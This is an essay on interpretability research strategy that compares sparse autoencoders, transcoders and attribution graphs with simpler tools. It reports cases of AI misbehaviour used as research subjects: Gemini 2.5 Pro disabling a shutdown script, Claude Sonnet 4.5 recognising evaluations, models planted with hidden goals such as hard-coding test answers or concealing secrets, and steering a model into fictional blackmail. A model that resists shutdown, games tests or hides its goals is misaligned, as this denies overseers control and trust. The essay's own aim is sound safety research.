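The third test is easy to misapply because a method can run on a new kind of input without explaining anything new. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extended PLT graphs to prompts with images, including one where the model miscounted the fingers on a six-fingered hand. This widens the method's range, but attention stayed frozen, and the researchers ran their interventions in a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers. Those interventions can confirm what the transcoders do, but they cannot show that the original model works the same way.

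The tests also do not measure what is lost with each change. Attributing attention to pairs of features does best in the table below, but it loses the prompt-independent weights of transcoders. A team that mainly studies how MLP layers transform information may be better off without this method.

| Change | Removes a named fault? | Improves a measure outside its training? | Explains new prompts? |
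|---|---|---|---|
| Attention replacement layer | No, although it aimed at unexplained attention | The team had no clear measure | No; it found only some recognisable heads |
| Attention attribution through feature pairs | Largely, for unexplained attention | Yes; interventions changed attention and answers as predicted | Yes, including the multiple-choice and banana questions |
| Complete Replacement Models | Yes by design, for unexplained attention | Partly; Lorsa units match SAE features on interpretability | Not shown by the Dallas example |
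| Skip connections in PLTs | No | Generally not on GPT-2; somewhat on Llama | Not shown |
| End-to-end fine-tuning | No | No; the replacement score fell | Not shown |
| MOLT | Aims at shattered geometry | Open | Open |
| *CLT-Forge* | Reduces the cost of training on small models | Not its aim; it matches existing CLTs | No, but more groups can now look for them |

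## Testing the refined method against cheaper tools

A change to an interpretability method can remove a known fault and explain new prompts, and still not be worth the extra work. A researcher who spends weeks training transcoders to learn why a model gave a certain answer may find that a colleague learned the same thing in an afternoon by rewording the prompt. To rule this out, a team has to try quicker tools on the same problem.

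### Choosing the goal, the task and the first tool

Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends starting from the real goal, which it calls a North Star. This usually concerns future AI systems that nobody can study yet, so the team then chooses a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that gives evidence of progress towards the North Star. For example, if the North Star is to identify the hidden goals of powerful future systems, a suitable proxy task is to train a hidden goal into a current model and see whether investigators who don't know it can find it.

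A proxy task is useful only if success on it would make researchers believe they were closer to the real goal. The team thinks lowering an SAE's reconstruction error fails this requirement. Even a good proxy task can mislead people who optimise for it too hard. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

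The team follows method minimalism, which means it tries the simplest methods first and uses or invents complicated ones only when the simple ones have failed. The simple methods include prompting, steering, linear probes and reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

The team followed this rule when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being switched off. The model was solving maths problems in a command-line environment when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation without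 examining its activations. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resist even with this instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

How simple a method is to use depends on what a team already has. Google DeepMind says that anyone with a trained cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and an easy way to generate attribution graphs should treat them as a standard tool. If a model has no public transcoders, the team has to train them first.

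A fair comparison also requires giving each method a similar amount of tuning and of a skilled person's time, and counting the work of collecting labelled examples. Neglecting the simpler tool makes the refined method look better than it is, as happened when SAE probes could combine information across tokens but the ordinary probes they were compared with could not. The opposite mistake is to give people a new tool in raw form and blame the method when they can't use it.

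### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 invented scenarios where it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of these scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 took none. But more than 80% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the situation looked like a test, so it may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

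Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes an attempt to separate the two explanations. The researchers collected fourteen directions in the model's activations that might represent awareness of being tested. Four came from contrastive pairs of prompts. For one pair, the researchers took the activations on the last token of "The following is a fictional scenario." and subtracted those for "The following is a real scenario." The other ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The researchers then steered the model away from each direction in turn and repeated the test.

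Steering with each of the fourteen directions made the model remark less often on testing. Some directions also made it misbehave in as many as 8–9% of the scenarios, but with most the rate was 1–5% or zero. Steering away from ten random SAE features produced no misaligned actions, so the effect was not just due to disturbing the model.

Google DeepMind uses this case to argue for method minimalism. In its account, the best method was a steering vector from a single contrastive pair, which revealed misalignment about 8% of the time, and SAEs did no better despite the field's extensive work on them. The system card's text gives the same percentage but does not rank contrastive pairs above SAE features. In a second experiment, an automated auditor tested the model over several turns. The card reports that both the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content and the contrast between fictional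 and real scenarios increased several kinds of concerning behaviour in that experiment.

The experiment was also not designed to compare the two kinds of direction. The researchers adjusted the steering strengths by hand, and they scaled the SAE directions to a standard length but did not do the same for the contrastive ones. The card's text therefore supports something closer to a tie. A tie still favours the contrastive pair, because making one takes two short prompts, while making an SAE takes a large training run.

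The SAE features did help in another way, because the researchers could search them without first specifying a concept. They compared an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one and looked for the features whose activity on the test scenarios had increased most during training. Several features for fake or fictional content were among the top ten, which suggested that the model had become better at recognising tests.

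The 8% figure is not a reliable estimate of the model's true rate of misalignment. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the rate from zero to only a few percent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4 without steering. On a third set, about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. The steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning, or the steering directions may have contained something related to ethical behaviour as well as to tests. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explains only part of the model's good behaviour.

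None of these experiments used attribution graphs. The system card does not explain the mechanism behind the effect, but suggests that circuit-finding methods might reveal it. The case provides evidence about SAE features as steering directions, but little evidence about whether transcoders and attribution graphs are worth the extra effort.

### What attribution graphs have delivered

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of their prompts, so a team with similar skill and tools should expect to trace about four prompts for each one that yields such insight. They say the figure is hard to pin down, and they both developed the method and decided what counted as satisfying. Even in the successful cases, they think they uncovered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. There is no matching figure for a cheaper tool on the same prompts, so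 nobody knows how many of these insights testing the model with a few well-chosen prompts would have produced.

Some of the insights surprised the researchers. They began tracing the rhyming couplet assuming that the model improvises, but found planned rhymes in the graph. To find these with a linear probe, someone would have had to suspect that the model plans, guess where to look, and collect labelled examples of planned words. Even the Google DeepMind team, which is otherwise critical of sparse dictionaries, lists the discovery of planning among the successes of these dictionaries.

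A sparse dictionary is supposed to be useful when nobody has a concept and labelled examples of it yet. A detection test removes this advantage by supplying both, which a probe needs to work. SAE probes rarely beat ordinary ones on 113 datasets, which is practical evidence about detection but doesn't test discovery. Google DeepMind also mentions a detection study in which SAEs seemed better at finding personal information in text, although they did worse when the text was only in English.

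In a fair test of a discovery tool, only the organisers know the answer. They can plant a secret in a model and ask investigators to find it. They can also ask investigators to predict the effect of changing a feature or a prompt, then make the change to check the prediction.

### Searching for planted secrets

In one such experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden objective, and three of four teams found it. Google DeepMind considers this great work but an imperfect proxy. The teams had access to a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so part of the task was searching text.

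Human teams are also hard to find, and they can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator instead. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained it not to confess. They used four combinations of training methods for each behaviour, which produced 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It could write 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times with each tool on each model.

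With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool was text completion, in which the model continues raw text without the usual chat format. It reached 58.0%, but only when another model wrote a varied set of texts for the agent to use. Without that help, text completion and two similar tools scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat alone. Help in using a tool therefore mattered more here than access to it, so a comparison has to control for effort.

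SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. They did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, raising the agent's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of governmental systems, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But the agent succeeded in 15 runs on the same model with each of two tools that needed only prompts and outputs.

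Another model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can provide the right evidence without helping the investigator reach the right conclusion.

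Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found a similar ranking. They trained models to hide a secret word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret using various tools. Prefilling worked best. This means writing the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and letting the model continue. It succeeded more than 90% of the time with the instruction and the gender, but much less often with the secret word. SAE features also helped, but less than prefilling.

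SAEs did worse here partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret internally, which leaves little for the SAE to detect. An attribution graph would have the same limitation, since it describes only what is active on the prompt.

Planted secrets may even make the task too easy for tools that examine activations, because narrow training can leave unusually clear traces. In an earlier version of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the three kinds of model without mixing unrelated conversations into the data, and these tools then looked unrealistically effective at finding the secret word.

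Both studies tested SAEs, not transcoders, so attribution graphs have not yet been tested this way. They may be poorly suited to such a test because a graph explains one output on one prompt. The investigator must first find a prompt on which the hidden behaviour appears, which is much of the difficulty in *AuditBench*. Even a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes, and an agent that missed the meaning of a few SAE features would need a lot of help to read one. A more suitable test might give the investigator a suspicious answer and have them work out why the model gave it, using models that give the same answer for different planted reasons.

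### Graphs and probes on the same task

Direct comparisons between attribution graphs and cheaper tools are rare. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) made the clearest one in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They tried to judge from Llama 3.1 8B's internal computation whether a step in its chain of thought was correct. They trained per-layer transcoders, built an attribution graph for each step, and reduced the graph to numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly they influenced the output and how densely they were connected. A classifier then used these numbers to predict whether the step was wrong.

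The other methods included a linear probe and a small neural network, both trained on the model's average activations over the step, and several measures of the model's confidence in its output. The table gives the AUROC scores (guessing gives 0.5):

| Task | Graph classifier | Linear probe | Small neural network | Best cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 0.759 | 0.529 | 0.536 | 0.588 |
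| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.542 | 0.544 | 0.765 |
| School maths problems in words | 0.702 | 0.559 | 0.560 | 0.626 |

The graph classifier outperformed the best simpler method on all three tasks, and that method was a confidence measure each time. Its lead was large on arithmetic. This is the best evidence so far that graphs contain information about a model's mistakes that simpler tools miss.

This result does not yet show that people should use graphs to catch mistakes. At a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier also flags 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in the word problems. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on the word problems, lower than a confidence measure that needs no training. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation to be a practical checker and present it as a scientific instrument.

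The comparison also leaves out the simplest method, reading the step. The labels for the logic and arithmetic tasks came from a program that checks each step. For the word problems, they came mostly from a larger language model that read the text, and people reviewed a substantial part of its work. On these tasks, a calculator or a larger model would therefore beat the graph classifier almost by definition. Graphs would have an advantage only where the error can't be found by reading the text, for instance when the written reasoning differs from what the model computes.

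It is also unclear how much the graph's structure contributes. When the researchers removed all the numbers that describe connections between nodes, the arithmetic score fell only from 0.925 to 0.909. Removing the numbers on individual nodes' activity and influence lowered it to 0.883. Testing a classifier that used only the transcoder's activations, with no tracing, would show how much of the advantage requires a graph.

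Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to look for possible reasons for mistakes, which a probe does not provide. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model worked out 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 before adding the second 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained a strongly active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When they set this feature to zero, the model added first and got the right answer, 147. They corrected another mistake by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two examples show that such repairs are possible but not how often they work. A reminder in the prompt about the order of operations might have worked as well.

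Probes and graphs can also work together. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace attribution graphs back from a linear probe's direction instead of from an output token. The probe detects a concept in the model, and the graph shows which CLT features produced it, even if the concept never appears in the answer. Properties of these graphs accounted for 84% of the variation in the probes' accuracy across four categories of concept, so the graphs helped to explain when a probe works.

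Two projects on backtracking, where a model writes something like "Wait" and reconsiders, show how tools that need few resources and tools that need many can address different parts of the same problem. Google DeepMind describes one project in which researchers compared the next-token predictions of a reasoning model with those of its base model. The predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". After that word, the base model could continue reasonably well. This suggested that reasoning training had mostly taught the model when to backtrack. The researchers then let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

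*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used transcoders to represent what reasoning training had changed, and used a graph to trace why a model wrote "Wait". The largest contributions came from features that promote such words. Most of the remaining influence on those features came directly from the prompt's tokens, and the answer the model was about to reconsider made no meaningful contribution. The graph identified some of the parts involved but did not show why the model reconsidered its answer. The two projects used different tests, so their results don't show which approach is better, but the simpler one produced a hypothesis that could be tested by building something.

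### Predicting which feature will change the answer

Anyone who reads attribution graphs will find features that look alike but have different effects. In May 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a small prediction test involving this problem. When Claude is asked for the colour of grass, two features activate that both seem to represent green. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other changes nothing. The second feature connects to later features for web colour codes, and suppressing it does change the answer when the question asks for such a code.

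The researchers collected ten groups of three to five CLT features that looked alike. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one, and varied the information it received. The score is the normalised rank of the correct feature:

$$\text{normalised rank} = \frac{\text{predicted rank} - 1}{\text{number of features} - 1}$$

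A score of 0 means that the correct feature always came first, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same text and the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same text and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The transcoder design was meant to provide these connections, and they helped more than the output tokens did, but the improvement is modest. In a group of five, a score of 0.457 puts the correct feature at an average rank of about 2.8, and 0.355 moves it to 2.4, while guessing would put it at 3. The test also used only ten groups. The researchers repeated the ranking with the features in different orders, which reduces the effect of order but doesn't add new cases, and they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

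The usual labels predicted almost nothing in this test, partly because the researchers chose features that looked alike. But people who label the nodes of a graph rely heavily on the text that activates each feature, and the test suggests that labels based on this text are not enough to choose between close candidates.

The simpler alternative is to suppress each candidate feature and observe the effect. With five features and a short prompt, this takes five runs and gives a direct answer. Predicting the effects from the connections between features would save work only when there are too many candidates to try, or when each run takes a lot of compute.

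An audit is closer to that situation. The researchers had several features related to desperation and wanted to know which could make Claude Haiku 4.5 blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing desperation. In this single case the prediction was right, since strengthening the first feature made the model blackmail and strengthening the others had no effect.

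### Whether proxy tasks favour quick interventions

Judging research by proxy tasks may shape what researchers study. A steering vector or a reworded prompt can improve a score within days, whereas an account of how a model works may take years to become useful. Examining a model's internals also takes more resources than prompting it. If both approaches are judged by the same score, teams may keep the methods that improve it and drop work that only explains something. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin.

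Google DeepMind replies that a proxy task can be a falsifiable prediction that follows from an explanation, and need not involve improving a model. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, removing it should make the model answer harmful requests. The team also agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity without a task, though its members disagree about how many. It thinks the field already does too much of this, because many researchers enjoy it most. It advises exploring for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a prediction to test.

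This answers much of the objection, because predictions test understanding. Attribution graphs have already passed some tests of this kind, such as the swap of Texas for California in the Dallas prompt. But a researcher who suspected that the model reasons in two steps could have made the same prediction without a graph, and perhaps tested it with a steering vector from a few prompts about the two states. To show that a graph is worth the extra work, researchers should use it to make a prediction that people with less demanding tools would not make or would get wrong.

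Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on Sonnet 4.5, finds proxy tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, according to Google DeepMind. His team began the steering experiment because they were curious what would happen if the model believed it was in real use. Several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave, so the team had to explore further to understand the effect. Using the rate of misbehaviour as a target would have ruined the experiment, because the winning vector might simply have made the model behave badly. Google DeepMind considers Lindsey's team unusually successful at this kind of exploration. It attributes part of that success to the team's early access to new models, where there is a high chance of finding something interesting, and expects that many other researchers lack this advantage.

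## Deciding whether to refine or to reallocate

Google DeepMind and Anthropic had access to much the same evidence about SAEs in early 2025, but they spent the following year differently. They disagreed about what the method was for, how valuable success would be, and how soon the work had to produce useful results. A team that wants to follow either lab should first check whether it shares that lab's views on these questions.

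### Google DeepMind's reasons

Smith and colleagues predicted that if SAEs were eventually going to help with hard problems, such as telling whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, they should already make something possible that is difficult without them. Success on a practical task would be a sign that the method deserved more refinement. Even if SAEs failed, the task could still be used to test later versions.

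The team changed course because the result on harmful requests was bad and other studies had found similar weaknesses in probing, unlearning and steering. No single result was enough to persuade the team, because nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best. But the team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, people should not have found it so hard to show cases where they beat simpler tools. The few clear wins mostly involved simple concepts, such as whether a piece of text is a regular expression, a pattern programmers use to search text.

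These results were not fully independent. Members of the DeepMind team had worked on the probing and unlearning studies, and all the studies relied mainly on Gemma models. A weakness specific to the SAEs for those models could have affected several results. The probing study was repeated on a Llama model, which makes this less likely for probing, but not for unlearning or steering.

Based on this pattern, the team predicted that SAEs and related techniques, including transcoders and crosscoders, were unlikely to be a gamechanger soon and "plausibly never will be". It also argued that the field's large investment in SAEs had made most sense while they seemed able to transform the rest of interpretability, and was harder to justify once that looked unlikely, even if SAEs remained useful.

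The Google DeepMind team also saw more promise in three other directions: comparing versions of a model to see what training had changed, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting reasoning models. By December 2025, it could point to behaviour in real models that researchers had for years only predicted, such as recognising tests. It also thought that a researcher could make a large contribution much more easily on reasoning models than on SAEs, because fewer people had explored reasoning models.

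The last premise is that the team's work should pay off within about ten years. The team especially values work that pays off in two to five years, because it thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, may arrive that soon. It would favour short steps even if AGI were 20 years away, because it believes research moves faster when researchers regularly find out whether they are making progress. The team concedes that someone confident that AGI is far off would share less of its urgency.

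Nanda, who runs the team, told Robert Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that he had once seen a "low chance of incredibly big deal" in interpretability and now saw a "high chance of medium big deal". He did not expect researchers to understand models deeply and reliably before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level systems, so he wanted several imperfect safeguards, including interpretability.

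### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's reasons are spread over several research notes and papers. In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem in the field, followed by how to get from understandable pieces to an understanding of the whole model. He thought sparse dictionaries had since brought very significant progress on superposition, and he listed five remaining hurdles. He was optimistic about them because they were relatively unexplored and researchers could work on them in parallel, whereas superposition had often held up work on problems that depended on it.

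Olah considered SAEs a success that had exposed the next problems, while Smith and colleagues asked whether SAEs could beat other tools at a particular job. Both assessments can be right, because an SAE can reveal many of a model's concepts and still make a poor classifier.

SAEs did not show how features act on one another to produce an output. Transcoders supply fixed weights between features, so Anthropic's team could identify a specific capability that its redesign added. The team could also reuse the code and experience from its large SAEs with a different training target, and each round of experiments gave it ideas for the next.

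This purpose helps explain why the negative results gave Anthropic less reason to stop. Ameisen and colleagues wanted to uncover the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour, and a linear probe cannot do that however well it detects harmful requests. But identifying a missing capability does not show that it is worth the effort of developing, and Google DeepMind's practical tasks are a better guide to whether it is.

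### What each laboratory kept

Neither laboratory dropped its earlier work completely. People at DeepMind were still working on the redesigned dictionaries after the team had lowered the priority of SAE research. In August 2025, five months after DeepMind's announcement, Nanda was a core author of the joint review by Lindsey and colleagues, and he and Jack Lindsey wrote its section on future work. DeepMind's researchers also contributed a faster way to run the decoders of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), a method they had developed during their own work on CLTs.

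On 19 December 2025 the company released Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each of the five sizes comes in a basic version and a chat version. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists the following contents:

| Type of dictionary | Coverage |
|---|---|
| SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs | Every layer of all ten models |
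| Transcoders, with and without skip connections | Every layer of all ten models |
| Crosscoders that join four layers | Every model size |
| CLTs | The models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters |

The release offers each type of SAE and transcoder for every layer in two sizes, with about 16,000 or 262,000 features, and at two levels of sparsity. It offers many more settings at four depths in each model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. The company believes this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory to date.

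That is a lot of computing for a lower-priority method. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains it as a response to "a surge of recent work" that used SAEs to study models and analyse circuits. The announcement repeats that fundamental research on such tools is still a lower priority. These positions are consistent, because a team can supply a tool that others want without spending its own time redesigning it.

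The release also included fixes for known faults. The team used a form of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption, and it penalized features that are active on a large share of tokens, which Smith and colleagues had also tried to address in March. It fine-tuned dictionaries for the chat models, an approach that had helped in the test on harmful requests. For attribution graphs, the team recommended transcoders with skip connections. It found these connections strictly beneficial, although the joint review had found little benefit from them on GPT-2.

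Anthropic also used methods other than CLTs. It studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 using simple contrasts between prompts, and in its work on the later Claude Opus 4.6 it used such contrasts to pick out groups of relevant features. In June 2026, Anthropic called SAEs a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour but described two practical problems: even a short transcript produces thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of them reflect grammar or particular words.

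Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried to solve both problems with a turn-averaged SAE. They averaged the residual stream over the tokens in one turn of a conversation and trained an SAE to reconstruct the average. If 100 features are active per token, an ordinary SAE gives 50,000 activations for a 500-token turn, while a turn-averaged SAE with the same sparsity gives 100. They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The turn-averaged features identified a turn among ten random ones less often than ordinary features did (74% against 95%), because they contain fewer specific words. But the judge preferred them as a full description of the turn 77% of the time.

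This further refinement of the SAE addressed a fault the team had encountered in audits. It did not replace CLTs. A month earlier, Anthropic had used CLT features to predict which of several similar features would change a model's answer, and expected the technique to work for other directions in the residual stream too.

### Google DeepMind's forecast so far

Smith and colleagues had given up the hope that a little more work on SAEs would make models very easy to understand. Eighteen months after DeepMind's announcement, that forecast has held up, and transcoders have not made models very easy to understand either. Attribution graphs still leave most prompts without a satisfying explanation and take a lot of manual work, and nobody has yet tested them in audits with planted secrets.

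The team's prediction that SAEs would remain useful in some situations has also held up. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described SAEs as "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations that nobody expected. He thought they worked less well than steering vectors and probes when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Google DeepMind's own list of discoveries includes planning, which Anthropic found with CLT features. Users had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025, which shows interest in the method but not how often it helped.

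However, the forecast was fairly safe, because most new methods never change a whole field and the team gave neither a date nor a measure of what would count as a gamechanger. A forecast about a specific test would be more informative. The joint review proposes one such test, which measures how long investigators with different tools take to get from a surprising behaviour to a correct, confirmed explanation. If teams with attribution graphs were clearly faster than equally skilled teams without them, that would be strong evidence against DeepMind's pessimism.

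A correct forecast also would not show that Anthropic chose badly, because an unlikely success can be worth attempting if it would be valuable enough. There is no fair comparison with what DeepMind gained by leaving, either. The DeepMind team believes that its new approach has already proved more promising, but its leading example, the steering of Sonnet 4.5, is Anthropic's work. DeepMind's own study of shutdown resistance shows that reading and rewording prompts can solve some problems quickly. We can't tell from either case what the same people would have achieved with another year on transcoders.

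### The case for ambitious reverse engineering

How much a success would be worth depends on the goal. In its December post, the Google DeepMind team gave up the goal of almost completely reverse-engineering networks. The team thinks a network has some clear structure that shows the main factors behind its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It attributes the field's successes to the clear structure and sees little progress on the rest. It also cites self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for a part that researchers have switched off, making the experiment's result unclear.

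A few days later, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defended that goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares experiments on a model's outputs to debugging a program with print statements, where each attempt reveals a little and the overall picture can mislead. He compares understanding the mechanism to using a proper debugger, which exposes several wrong assumptions at once. This matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model may be secretly working against its developers.

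His other argument is about future systems, which may be very different from today's. If developers know why a safety technique works, and not just that it seems to, they have a better chance of anticipating when it will fail.

Gao also argues that ambitious research does get feedback. In one demanding test, researchers predict each feature's activations from a written explanation alone, then run the model with the predictions in place of the real activations. If the model still performs well, the explanations were good. Other tests check that a proposed circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Gao says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest such tests, so the field uses weaker ones and can measure its progress by moving to stronger ones.

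As evidence of progress, Gao compares circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. A circuit from a 2022 study includes more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. His team's recent circuits need about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. The main weakness of the comparison is that his team trained new models to have few connections, while the earlier researchers explained an existing model. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that his team could extend its techniques to existing models.

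One commenter replied that nobody can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a full answer to one question requires checking that nothing hidden elsewhere overturns it. The commenter saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only to explain models more reliably than simpler methods do. Another commenter gave a different reason to keep going, which is that developers who use an interpretability tool to correct a model may push the model towards hiding what the tool detects. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade and could let developers correct the cause of the problem. This commenter would call an approach promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

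The dispute also concerns the ten-year limit. Richard Ngo, the commenter who cited Newton and Darwin, asked readers to imagine the two scientists considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. He prefers scientific work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and fears that pragmatic projects may drift from making models safer towards producing evidence to persuade politicians. Rohin Shah, who co-signed DeepMind's March post, answered that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. Shah thinks this work substantially reduces the expected risk from AI, while Ngo doubts that it does so reliably.

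Gao counts Anthropic's circuit tracing among the ambitious approaches, and says it gives up some rigour so that it can work on the largest models. But he does not argue for refining sparse dictionaries in particular. He used to work on SAEs, and his team now pursues the ambitious goal with sparse models. A team can therefore keep the ambitious goal but change methods, or continue using sparse dictionaries for modest goals, as Google DeepMind has done.

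### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that refining a method takes a team one year and succeeds with probability 0.2. A success is worth 10 units and a failure is worth nothing. Other work yields 3 units a year at a steady rate. If the team commits to the refinement at once, it can expect

$$0.2 \times 10 = 2$$

which is less than 3, so it should do the other work.

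Now suppose that the first three months of the refinement also serve as a trial. If the team stops after the trial, it has nine months left for other work, worth 2.25. A trial that always reveals the outcome gives

$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 2.25 = 3.8$$

The refinement is no more likely to succeed than before, but the team no longer spends a full year on a failure. Real trials make mistakes. Suppose that the trial passes 80% of the refinements that would succeed and rejects 70% of those that would fail:

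| Refinement | Trial result | Probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | Pass | 0.16 | 10 | 1.60 |
| Would succeed | Reject | 0.04 | 2.25 | 0.09 |
| Would fail | Pass | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Would fail | Reject | 0.56 | 2.25 | 1.26 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 2.95 |

This is slightly worse than doing the other work from the start. A trial that provides no information gives 2.25, because the team loses three months and then switches to the other work anyway.

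The calculation also shows how likely success must be before refining is worth it. If *p* is the probability of success, each option breaks even with the other work as follows:

$$\text{no trial:}\quad 10p = 3, \qquad p = 0.3$$

$$\text{perfect trial:}\quad 10p + 2.25(1-p) = 3, \qquad p \approx 0.1$$

$$\text{imperfect trial:}\quad 8p + 2.25\,(0.2p + 0.7(1-p)) = 3, \qquad p \approx 0.21$$

With the imperfect trial, a team should therefore go ahead at a probability of 0.25 but not at 0.2. Above about 0.5, it is better off committing without the option of stopping, because the trial would reject too many good refinements.

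Shortening the trial from three months to two weeks would also raise the expected value from 2.95 to about 3.33, if the trial stayed as accurate. Shorter trials are usually less accurate, so the team has to balance speed against accuracy.

The value of success is the hardest number to choose. If the team thinks a deeper understanding of models is worth 20 units instead of 10, committing at once gives 4 units, and refining is the better choice without any trial. Two teams can therefore agree on all the evidence about a method and still make opposite choices, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind may have done.

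### Conditions that favour refining

Five conditions make refinement a better bet, each corresponding to a part of the calculation. Sparse dictionaries meet some of them only partly.

A team is more likely to succeed at refining a method if it knows what is wrong with it. Anthropic could state one fault precisely, that SAEs do not show how a model computes its features. In DeepMind's test on harmful requests, better training text closed part of the gap, but DeepMind could not tell which of several possible causes explained the rest.

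The case for refining a method depends partly on whether the change addresses the fault that matters. Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) address SAEs' failure to show how a model computes its features, but not feature splitting, feature absorption or reconstruction error. A team that needed reliable detection therefore had little reason to expect transcoders to help. The redesign also added the risk that an attribution graph shows steps the model does not take, and a realistic estimate of success has to allow for such side effects.

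**The refinement faces an early test that it could fail.** Transcoders met this condition as dictionaries. In the study by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, each dictionary took at most a few hours to train, and the transcoders could have turned out less accurate or less readable than SAEs. The condition was mostly unmet for the larger goal of using attribution graphs to explain a large model's behaviour better than tools that need fewer resources. Researchers had to build the whole system before they could test that, and they have still made few such comparisons.

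**A failure leaves something useful.** If a failed year in the invented example still left code and trained dictionaries worth 1 unit, the imperfect trial would give 3.19 instead of 2.95, making refining the better choice. Both laboratories met this condition well, because much of the software for training, storing and displaying features works for both SAEs and transcoders. Past spending counts only if it makes future work cheaper or more useful, so the cost of training a dictionary is no reason to keep using it.

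**Few others are doing the same work.** If another team has a 0.2 chance of producing the same refinement, a second attempt adds something only if that team fails, which has a 0.8 chance. This lowers the value of committing at once from 2 to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. In early 2024 many people were improving SAEs, but few were working on transcoders. Since March 2025, several groups have trained transcoders for open models, so a newcomer there is more likely to duplicate others' work than Anthropic was, though only Anthropic can trace the circuits of its closed models.

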